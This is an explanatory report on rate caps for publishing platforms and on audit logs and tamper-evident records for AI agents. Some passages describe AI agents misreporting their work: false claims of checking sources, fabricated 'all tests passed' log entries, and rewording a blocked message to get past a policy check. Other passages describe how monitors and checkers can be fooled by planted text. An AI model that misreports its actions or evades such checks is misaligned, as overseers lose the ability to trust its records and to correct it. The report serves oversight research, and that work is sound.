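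Wikipedia's policy also says bots should make about one edit every ten seconds on non-urgent tasks and about one every five on urgent tasks. Like GitHub's ten-second pause, the slower rate still permits 8,640 actions a day, far more than volunteers could read closely. The limit gives people some time to stop a faulty bot, but requiring approval for specific tasks restricts volume more. Operators need approval to create articles in bulk, for example, even at a slow rate.

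Approved bots can also publish in very large volumes. The Swedish edition of Wikipedia gave Lsjbot's operator permission to run the program, which wrote short articles by filling templates from databases. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that Lsjbot could produce up to 10,000 articles a day. How well an approval system works depends mostly on the judgment of the people who approve the task. It's hard to say how much a limit on the edit rate adds, since the same bots are subject to both the limit and the approval requirement.

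In September 2023, Amazon lowered the limit on new titles in Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. It told the Guardian that the new limit was three a day. Amazon said in its announcement that it was acting to protect against abuse and had not seen a spike in publishing numbers. It expected the change to affect very few publishers and let them ask for exceptions.

Three books a day is 1,095 a year, and hardly any human author could write close to that many. The limit can stop a program from uploading hundreds of titles a day through one account, but it does little about smaller abuses. A month before the change, the writer Jane Friedman found about half a dozen books on Amazon that falsely carried her name and read like AI output. One account could publish six such books in two days without exceeding the cap.

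Opening a second Amazon account takes some effort because the company asks for tax and bank details from the people it pays. This should make its cap harder to evade than Moltbook's. Amazon didn't release counts of new titles from before and after the change, so there is no public measure of what the cap prevented. The company's statement that few publishers would notice suggests that the cap had little effect on the total number of new titles.

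### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

Older evidence comes from human users of WhatsApp, a messaging service that limits forwarding. These limits restrict how fast a message spreads, but not how much anyone writes.

In July 2018, after false rumours on WhatsApp contributed to mob killings in India, the company began limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was five in India and 20 elsewhere, and it became five worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, WhatsApp reduced it to one for messages that had passed through a chain of at least five forwards.

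In 2019, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. A group could hold 256 people, so one forward to five groups could still reach 1,280, and the user could then forward the message to five more. The rule set no daily total. It worked by making mass forwarding tedious for a person, which is hardly an obstacle for a program that can repeat the action in a loop.

WhatsApp reported that the five-chat limit reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. Weeks after the stricter rule of April 2020, it reported a 70% fall in the number of highly forwarded messages. These effects are large, but they come from the company's own before-and-after figures, and outsiders had no access to the data. The pandemic was also changing what people shared during the weeks covered by the second figure. A forwarding limit slows accurate health advice as much as rumours, and neither figure measures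 how many of the missing forwards were false.

De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) studied the question independently in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They used data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to build a model in which messages spread between users like an infection. In simulations, tighter forwarding limits delayed the spread considerably but didn't stop highly viral messages from getting through the network.

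The simulations are compatible with WhatsApp's figures, because forwarding can fall by a quarter while the most contagious messages still reach most of the people they would have reached, only later. In the simulations, the researchers could change the limit and hold everything else constant. WhatsApp's figures can't isolate the limit's effect in this way. But the simulated users follow fixed rules, while real users may copy and paste a message to avoid the limit, or lose interest in it during the delay.

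### The cost to people who write a lot

A cap treats a careful author with many papers the same as a spammer with many papers. How much this matters depends on whether the cap applies only to submitters or to all authors. The stricter cap, on all authors, can hurt people who have written very little.

Some academic conferences cap the number of papers on which any one author may appear. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, set its limit at 25 for 2025. Suppose a professor appears on 26 papers, each written with a different student who has no other submission. The conference has to reject one of them to enforce the limit. The professor loses about 4% of their papers, while one student loses their only submission despite being within the limit.

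Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that with more than three authors, it can be impossible to remove the excess papers without harming someone who kept to the limit. They also examined two goals a conference could use to reduce the harm when choosing which papers to reject. The first is to minimise the loss of the worst-hit author. This is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The second is to minimise the average loss, which standard optimisation software can do quickly. The second goal is less protective, because the average can be low even when a student loses their only paper.

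arXiv's rule mostly avoids this unfairness, since the student can upload the joint paper on their own allowance. The price is that the rule is easier to get around. A cap on every author would stop a scientist from appearing on ten papers through four helpful colleagues, but it would bring back the professor's problem. A platform can make a cap harder to evade or gentler on co-authors, and it's difficult to do both.

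Avasthi's examples of people who lose under arXiv's cap include a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student who wants to post thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. The lab can avoid a delay if a co-author uploads the third paper. The student may not be able to, because a sole author has no co-author to help, and four thesis chapters would take two months to upload. The cap therefore seems to restrict productive people who work alone the most, and large teams the least.

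Avasthi also objects that a rejected paper uses up half its author's monthly allowance, even if the moderator made a mistake. Authors might then hold back the unusual or unfinished work that preprint archives exist to share. arXiv answers that moderators have to read rejected papers too. That is a good reason to count them if the limit is meant to ration moderators' time, but it doesn't help an author whose paper a moderator wrongly rejected.

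Uncapped submissions can also hurt legitimate authors. Dietterich said the volume of weak papers can delay good ones by days or weeks. Most researchers probably submit fewer than three papers a month and would benefit from a shorter queue. Cutts argues more broadly that publishing more papers isn't the same as making more scientific progress, so slower publication may do little harm. The alternatives can also be harsher than a cap. In August 2025, as Cutts notes, the Center for Open Science indefinitely suspended submissions to its general preprint server, which blocked careful authors as well as careless ones.

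If a small group causes the trouble, a cap aimed at that group would be fairer. Avasthi points out that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled, but the cap applies to physicists and mathematicians too. A cap on one category would spare them, but it might push some AI papers into neighbouring categories. Before October, arXiv's moderators could already limit individual submitters at their discretion. That approach is more precise, but someone has to examine each case, and arXiv is short of moderator time.

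Avasthi would rather have arXiv build better automated checks and process papers faster when they come with evidence of how they were produced, which could include raw data, code, version histories and a record of what AI tools did and who directed them. A productive lab with good records could then post ten papers quickly, while a paper mill without such evidence would wait for closer inspection. Avasthi expects these records to be easy for honest researchers to supply and much harder to fake convincingly in large numbers.

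## What a complete log has to record

An audit log is for people who weren't watching when something went wrong. If a woman complains that a post on an unattended blog makes a false claim about her, the investigator may have only the post's web address from which to trace the run that produced it. How far they can trace it depends mostly on what the harness recorded at the time.

### From a web address back to the run

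The investigator's questions determine which fields the log needs.

| Question | What the log has to record |
|---|---|
| What was posted? | The final text, the time, the account, the public address, and any later edit or deletion |
| From which sources and instructions? | A copy of each source as the agent fetched it, and the prompt as the model received it |
| By which model and configuration? | The model requested, the model that answered, its settings, and the version of every configuration file |
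| After which checks? | The name and version of each check, the text it examined, and the result |
| On whose authority? | The person who set up the run, the credential it used, and either an approval of this text or the decision to publish without one |

Every entry also needs a timestamp from the harness's clock and a run identifier, so that an investigator can separate overlapping runs.

The public address is easy to leave out because it often doesn't exist until the platform accepts the post. The harness has to add it to the run's record when the platform replies. If no reply comes, the harness should record the outcome as unknown until someone checks the site. Without the address, an investigator has to search the stored drafts for text that matches the page, which can fail if someone has edited the page since.

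A log has to include a copy of each source, not just a link, because the linked page may change. It also has to record the version of any instructions, such as an agent's personality file. A log that named the model but not that version would omit the cause of the large differences in length seen on Moltbook.

Even the right file may not match what the model received. In a long session, the harness often replaces earlier messages with a summary to save space, and that summary can omit an instruction such as "don't name private individuals". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

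Authority is probably the hardest thing to record. A login shows which account posted but not who wanted the post. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap. The credential is valid and every technical check passes, but nothing connects the action to a task that a person authorised. The paper cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. In an unattended pipeline, the authority comes from the decision to stop reviewing, so the log has to record who made that decision, when, and for which kinds of post.

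When a person does approve an item, the log should tie the approval to the exact text by recording a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. If the approved draft and the published post have different fingerprints, the text changed after approval. Shah and Kathrotia also record how many times the system has used each approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can carry out one approved action several times.

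### Attempts that never became public

A list of published posts omits everything the pipeline tried and failed to publish. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions, but it doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that a person approved a reworded version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent reworded its message to get past the check.

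The log has to record a request and its execution as separate events. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) makes this distinction because the two differ whenever there is software between the agent and the action. When GitHub's caps reject a batch, for example, a log of requests alone would overstate what the agent published, but the attempt would be missing from a log that recorded only publications.

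Failed attempts are also useful as warnings. A pipeline that publishes ten posts a day and has another 200 refused probably has a fault, but readers see only the ten posts. The operator's log should also include drafts that the agent abandoned before submitting them, because no one else can record those.

Blank fields are ambiguous. A missing approval could mean that nobody approved the post, that the rules didn't require approval, or that the software failed to record it. Recording "not required, under rule 7" or "refused" avoids this ambiguity. Nian and colleagues raise the same difficulty for whole phases of a run, such as review, and suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. They regard measuring such gaps as an open problem.

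### The five dimensions of Auditable Agents

Nian and colleagues offer a way to test whether a log is good enough. They distinguish *auditing*, which is reconstructing what happened, from *auditability*, the property of a system that makes this reconstruction possible. *Accountability*, the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible, depends on auditability.

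An audit should end in a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the protection on the evidence. Each part requires the log to have one property, and two metrics measure each property.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields recoverable for each recorded action |
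| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the log covers; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the log settle whether it complied? | Share of policies that the log can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the log can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
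| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against changes, on a four-level scale from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it |

The metrics come in pairs because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a blog publishes 100 posts and its log has an entry for each, but each entry contains only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct the post. The log's coverage rate is 100%, but the fidelity of its records is 25%. Similarly, a log that covers nine of a run's ten phases scores 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or 1,000.

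A system counts as auditable if it meets a chosen threshold on seven of the ten metrics. The other three, which cover delay, average chain length and verification time, measure how convenient an audit would be. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so an operator could set them low and call a poor log auditable.

Calculating the coverage rate also requires a count of all the actions that happened, including those missing from the log, so the operator needs a source other than the log. The site's archive can supply the count for publications, but there may be no such source for abandoned drafts.

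The framework's measure of delay depends on when the log first contains enough information to establish a violation. That could be as soon as the post is published, even if nobody opens the log for a month. The measure therefore differs from *detection delay*, which is the time between the first faulty publication and the moment someone notices.

### One article, with and without the approval field

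Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. A check can return "complies", "violates" or "undecidable". They prove that a policy is undecidable if it needs a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, because either of the other two results requires every field the policy needs. Adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help, since they contain the same fields.

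They say themselves that this isn't a deep result. It does have an awkward consequence for anyone who measures a log by its size, as an example shows. A blog has the rule "no post naming a private person without approval", and its harness produces this log for one article:

| Entry | Time | Event | Draft | Names a private person | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Timer starts the run for story 4812 with prompt version 12 | – | – | – |
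| 2 | 09:01 | Harness saves a copy of the council minutes | – | – | – |
| 3 | 09:04 | Agent requests publication; harness holds the draft | A | Yes | Pending |
| 4 | 09:20 | Editor opens the draft | A | Yes | Refused |
| 5 | 09:22 | Agent requests publication of a rewrite; harness holds the draft | B | Yes | Pending |
| 6 | 09:40 | Editor opens the draft | B | Yes | Granted |
| 7 | 09:41 | Harness publishes the post at /story-4812 | B | Yes | See entry 6 |

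To check the rule, a program starts at entry 7. The published text is draft B, which names a private person, so the rule requires approval. Entry 6 records an approval of draft B one minute before publication, so the post complies. The post would violate the rule if entry 6 contained "Refused" or if the harness had published draft A.

Without the approval column, the log shows only that an editor opened both drafts and that the harness published B a minute after the editor opened it. The editor may have approved B, or a bug may have published it after the editor refused it or closed it without deciding. The log therefore can't show whether the rule was followed, even if the harness records every mouse click, unless it also records the editor's decision.

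The proposition is slightly too strict for individual cases. If draft B named nobody, the post would comply whether or not anyone approved it, so an investigator would not need the missing column. But for posts that did name a private person, which the policy exists to govern, an investigator could not determine compliance without it.

The "complies" verdict also depends on the column for private persons. Some program or person had to interpret the draft to decide whether it named one. If they mistook a private individual for a local politician, the log would record a violation as compliance. Even a correct verdict doesn't establish that the article is true, since an editor can approve a false claim.

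### What happens when logs lack approvals

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, encountered the missing-field problem in real agent logs. They used a program that checks rules about the order of events to analyze recorded runs from three public collections for testing agents' security. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an outgoing email.

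The logs contained almost no approvals. AgentDojo, the largest collection, had none in 6,899 runs, and no collection had real timestamps. The checker treated a missing approval as a violation, so it flagged nearly every payment and every email, and a list of risky actions would have given the same result. It flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks that the researchers examined, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

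A checker that returned "undecidable" would have avoided the false alarms but caught no attacks. Better fields improved the check. When the researchers used the recorded recipient of each bank transfer and flagged only those that hadn't appeared in earlier account data, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6. Detection of attacks fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording at least twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, state before, state after, and how far the system trusts the source. The harness has all of these when it runs a tool, so recording them adds little overhead.

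An approval column is useful only if someone has a chance to approve the action. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start of each run and the agent then works alone, so the column would always be empty. In τ-bench, agents handling airline and retail tasks have to ask the user before changing anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change. A blog that wants approval for posts about private persons therefore needs a step in which someone gives or refuses it, even if all its other posts are published without review.

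### Three studies of whether better logs are practical

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three separate studies, all based on tools that members of their own group built.

In the study of existing software, a program called Agent Audit searched the code of six well-known open-source agent projects for security weaknesses. It reported 617 and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The study's argument is that software with basic security gaps probably can't produce trustworthy logs. This is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands may also be able to alter records, but the scan didn't examine what any of the projects logged.

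The number of real weaknesses may also be much lower. When the team scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, it produced 680 findings, and automatic triage classed 615 as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plug-ins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. But only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier.

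Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool, arguments, output, time and decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 95% of the delays were under 14.7 milliseconds. An article that takes thirty calls would be delayed by about a quarter of a second, which hardly matters when a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. These figures don't include the time a person needs to review a held call.

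Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle attacks they didn't think of. Aegis records which agent made a call but not always who gave that agent its task, which is the more relevant gap for logging. If one agent picks subjects and another writes and posts, the log may record only the second.

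In the study of missing logs, the researchers hid a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. Someone with the key can use it to work out which agent wrote each part of a text, even if the names and the log are gone. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. In a separate test with all identity labels removed, its agent-level attribution score was only 21–24%, though competing methods scored at most 4.2%.

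This method helps only if the operator built the signal in before anything went wrong. It also can't recover an approval, a source or a deleted prompt, because the published text contains no trace of them. None of the three studies includes a complete log-based audit of a deployed system with known violations. They show that better logging has manageable overhead, but not yet that an investigator could reach reliable verdicts with it.

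### Recorded actions and stated reasons

Many agents write an explanation of what they are doing, but it is an unreliable log because the model generates it in the same way as the article, and it can be wrong for the same reasons. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write every record to a store that the agent can't modify.

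Suppose an agent's notes for story 4812 include "I checked the claim against two sources", but the harness recorded only one fetch. The harness entry is stronger evidence because the software that carried out the fetch generated it automatically. The sentence in the notes could be a false memory, a phrase copied from the instructions, or a reference to something in the model's training data. Likewise, an agent's statement that it checked its own post for accuracy doesn't establish that it did.

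Text from outside can also make a log misleading. Kekatos and colleagues planted a line in the recorded runs that made an attacker's account look like a known contact. Their checker then cleared 94% of the bank transfers and 99% of the emails it had previously flagged. When they changed the rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, the trick stopped working. A publishing log should likewise list sources from the harness's record of fetched pages, not from the article's own references.

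The stated reasons are still worth keeping, labeled as the model's own text, because they can suggest where to look, for example by mentioning a source that the agent misread. Recorded actions can show that a page was in the prompt when the model wrote a sentence, but not that the page caused the model to write it.

Human approvals have a similar limit. Surapani and colleagues note that a digital signature can prove that the holder of a key authorised something, but not that the person understood or intended the result. An editor who approves "a round-up of this week's council news" may not have expected a paragraph about a neighbour's unpaid taxes. Logging the exact text the editor saw partly addresses this problem, although it can't show whether the editor read it.

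### What standard traces leave out

Operators can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its records consist of *spans*, each describing one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and that they had no official release as of August 21.

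The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* published before the move covers the model and configuration well. It has fields for the agent's name, ID and version, the model requested, the model that answered, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides weak coverage of the published item. It advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default, and it makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional. For a publishing tool, the arguments normally contain the article and the result contains its public address. A trace with the default settings could therefore show that the agent used a tool called "publish" at 09:41 without showing what it published or where. The listed fields for tool calls also don't include one for approval,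 so an operator would have to add it.

These choices suit the main purpose of such traces, which is to find slow or broken software. Engineers can also save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A 1% sample is enough to measure average speed, but it would probably not include the trace for a post that someone complains about.

Shah and Kathrotia compared formats on 240 agent runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a reused approval or a false source label. With OpenTelemetry-style traces, their checks detected 23.3% of the faults and raised false alarms on 35% of the normal runs. A plain log of tool calls detected 16.7% with no false alarms. Their own format, which records the origin of each piece of text and the use of each approval, detected 98.3%, also with no false alarms. They chose faults involving the information their format records, so the gap would likely be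 smaller for other faults.

### Storage, personal data and secrets

Text takes up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, not counting the full texts they refer to. If the blog publishes ten posts a day and each post needs 100 entries, the records add up to about 190 megabytes a year. Logs for agents that work by looking at a screen take up more space, because the screenshots from a thousand steps can run to gigabytes.

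Privacy is a more serious problem. A complete log contains the sources, the prompts and every rejected draft, so it may keep claims about a private person that an editor refused to publish. An agent that answers email may copy much of its owner's inbox into the log. Passwords can also end up there if they appear in a prompt or a tool call. Surapani and colleagues warn that this information makes the log a valuable target for attackers.

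One remedy is to keep identifiers, times, decisions and fingerprints in the main record and put the full texts in an encrypted store that few people can open. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data. An ordinary fingerprint gives little protection to short values such as names, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely names and compare them. For identifiers in the record, Shah and Kathrotia suggest fingerprints that also depend on a secret key. If names were fingerprinted this way, an investigator with the key could see that two posts concern the same person, while a thief without it would learn much less.

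Passwords are the easiest case because an investigator only needs to know which credential the agent used. The harness can replace the password with a label before it writes the entry.

Redacting other fields can make a policy undecidable. If the operator removes names from the drafts and keeps the result of the name check, a program can still apply the rule about private persons, but nobody can tell whether the check was right. Nian and colleagues list redaction and restricted access as possible answers but say they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

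Operators can also delete the full texts after a set time, unless the law requires them to keep records longer. If an article's fingerprint remains, it can still confirm that a reader's saved copy is exact, but it can't recreate an article that nobody saved.

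## How to tell whether a log is true

A log can contain every field an investigator needs and still be wrong. The log for story 4812 records that an editor refused draft A and later approved draft B. Someone could edit that log to turn the refusal into an approval. The harness could also fail to record the refusal, or record an approval nobody gave.

The best-known protections reveal only changes made after the harness writes an entry, including deletion. An investigator needs a record from someone else to find events that were never logged and entries that were false from the start.

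### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, software can add entries but can't change or delete them. In a database, for example, the operator can let the harness insert rows but not update or delete them. A faulty or hijacked harness then can't alter its past entries, though the database's owner still can by lifting the restriction.

A *hash chain* makes changes visible instead of preventing them. A *hash* is the technical name for a fingerprint, and a hash function, H, calculates it. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a chain, each hash covers the current entry and the previous hash:

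h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The table shows the chain for four entries, using invented hashes shortened to four characters. Real hashes often have 64.

| i | Entry e_i | Calculation | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:20 Editor refuses draft A | H(0000, e_1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:22 Agent submits draft B | H(7c1e, e_2) | a930 |
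| 3 | 09:40 Editor approves draft B | H(a930, e_3) | 15f8 |
| 4 | 09:41 Harness publishes draft B | H(15f8, e_4) | d26b |

If someone changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 1, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets a different hash, say 40b7 instead of 7c1e, and knows that something has changed. To hide the edit, the forger has to replace the first hash and recompute the second, third and fourth, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, say 8e53, so only someone who kept the old final hash, d26b, can detect the forgery.

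A hash chain protects a log against its own operator only if the latest hash regularly goes to someone the operator doesn't control. A saved hash protects all the entries before it, but the operator could still delete any entries added since the last hash was saved.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain means reading all of it. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data, according to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their own method needs three kilobytes. It builds on the *Merkle tree*, in which software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, is left. With four entries, the calculation is:

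```
a = H(e1)    b = H(e2)    c = H(e3)    d = H(e4)
p = H(a, b)               q = H(c, d)
root = H(p, q)
```

Suppose an auditor has saved the root hash of a four-entry log and wants to check the editor's approval, which is entry 3. The operator supplies the entry and two hashes, d and p. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d to get q, and hashes p with q to get a root. If this matches the saved root, entry 3 is unchanged. The auditor doesn't see the other three entries, which is useful if they contain refused drafts about private people. For 80 million entries, the proof takes about 27 hashes, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold.

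A Merkle tree can also provide a short proof that a log has only grown. An auditor who saved the root p when the log had two entries needs only q to check that the current root still covers those entries. If the operator had rewritten entry 1, no value of q would combine with p to produce the current root.

Someone has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows nobody will check an entry, the keeper can change it undetected. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor.

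### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a root. It reveals changes by an intruder who doesn't have the key, but the operator has it and can rewrite the log and sign the new root. Signatures still constrain the operator a little, because if two people receive conflicting signed roots for the same log and compare them, the operator can't plausibly blame someone else.

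To get an outside timestamp, the operator sends the root to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The operator can't later get the same date for a rewritten log unless the service helps. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), the RFC 3161 standard specifies the format of these timestamps.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to date documents that works even if the timestamp service is dishonest. Each customer sends only a hash of the document, which keeps the document private, and each certificate includes information from the one before. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence of certificates that other customers already hold. An investigator who doubts a date can ask the next customer for their certificate, then the customer after that, and so on. *The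 first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) recounts that a company called Surety has used the idea since 1995 and has published its current hash in the New York Times, where nobody could alter every printed copy.

Other researchers adapted these methods to logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a method for protecting log entries on a computer that an attacker later takes over. The method, published in 1999, protects only the entries recorded before the break-in. Certificate Transparency later brought Merkle trees into everyday use by publicly logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

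| Protection | Who could still change an entry unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Append-only storage | The owner of the storage |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Anyone who can recalculate it, if nobody else holds an earlier hash |
| Signature | The holder of the key, if nobody else holds an earlier signed root |
| Outside timestamp | The operator before the timestamp, or afterwards with the service's help |

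None of these protections reveals whether the harness left out an entry or whether an entry was false when written. A timestamp proves only that a hash existed by a certain time. If the harness records an invented approval at 09:40 and gets a timestamp at 09:41, the timestamp is valid even though nobody approved anything.

### What an outside anchor costs

*Anchoring* means regularly storing a log's latest hash somewhere the operator can't change it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a system that uses a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. For every 100 log entries, the software builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and combines it with the result for the previous batch:

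R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

It then publishes R_t and a link to the previous batch. No article text goes on the blockchain. If the operator deletes a whole batch, the next batch links to one that no longer exists.

The researchers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, their checker detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Once the software also sealed entries in Merkle batches, the checker detected every edit and deletion. The chain's results assume that the attacker leaves the later hashes alone. An attacker who recalculated them, as in the four-entry example, would escape detection every time unless someone held an earlier hash.

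Anchoring was necessary to detect a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. Both versions are internally consistent, so the checker detected none of the ten forks without anchoring. With anchoring, it detected all ten because the second version didn't match the published hashes.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The researchers measured the computation needed for publishing on a test version of Base, a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain. At the fees they assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on such a network and $6,885 on Ethereum. For a blog with ten posts a day and 100 log entries per post, that comes to about $8 a year on the cheaper network or about $25,000 on Ethereum.

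The operator can still rewrite entries that the system hasn't anchored yet. The study assumes one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. The blog produces only 1,000 entries a day, so a batch takes 2.4 hours on average. A slow pipeline should therefore anchor after each post instead of after a fixed number of entries. For this blog, the cost would be about the same.

Many operators won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who agree on a timestamp service in advance may find it cheaper and simpler. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties with no such agreement. Someone who complains about a blog post has no agreement with the operator, but a timestamp from a well-known service would probably be enough for them too. The researchers didn't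 test their system against these alternatives.

The paper states that the system doesn't guarantee completeness. A post that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log or on the blockchain.

### Valid seals on false logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the log afterwards. It uses the courtroom term "hearsay" for a log backed only by its writer's word.

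One experiment added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which the model appeared to report that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs, because the hash function produces a valid hash for any text, true or false.

Logs can also be wrong without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 ordinary runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the logs omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 logs had at least one gap. Each log still looked complete. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from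 SWE-agent. A publishing harness with the same flaw would not record the attempts to publish that it rejected.

The researchers also audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log that the framework wrote itself, and the other thirteen had no such log. An AI model did the audit by reading the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no log that met the standard. People checked other parts of the audit but not these verdicts. The sample left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

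A second scoring placed each framework's session record on a ladder of integrity levels.

| Level | What exists | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lasting record, or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use | 14 |
| 1 | An append-only record from a single writer, with or without its own hash chain | 2 |
| 2 | A second writer outside the framework, and a comparison of the two records | 0 |
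| 3 | Level 2, with the latest hash anchored outside | 0 |
| 4 | A ledger that several parties keep | 0 |

An anchored log with a single writer, such as the one in *Agent Flight Recorder*, doesn't have its own level. It is much better than a level 1 log at revealing later changes, but no better at revealing omissions or false entries.

### How well readers detect altered logs

A careful reader might notice inconsistencies in a log. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses do fourteen coding tasks. Eight were small reconstructions of faults from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each.

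Three AI models then read the logs. They correctly named the fault in the code in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They overstated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

The researchers also made altered copies of 115 logs by removing, changing or adding one item in each. They refined the alterations until a model that saw each log and its altered copy side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The readers saw only one version at a time.

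| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| People (majority of three) | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The study treats Claude Sonnet 5 as the best reader because Gemini flagged so many clean logs, even though Claude noticed only about half of the alterations. For both models, the percentage of altered logs flagged was 43.5 points higher than the percentage of clean logs flagged, so the choice between them depends on how rare altered logs are. If 10 logs in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them along with 51 clean ones. Gemini would flag about 9 along with 413 clean ones, which is probably too many to investigate.

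Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether each log from the aider experiment was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the faithful logs than of the incomplete ones. A stronger model might notice more of the clumsy edits, but no reader can detect an omission from the log alone if the rest of the log is consistent.

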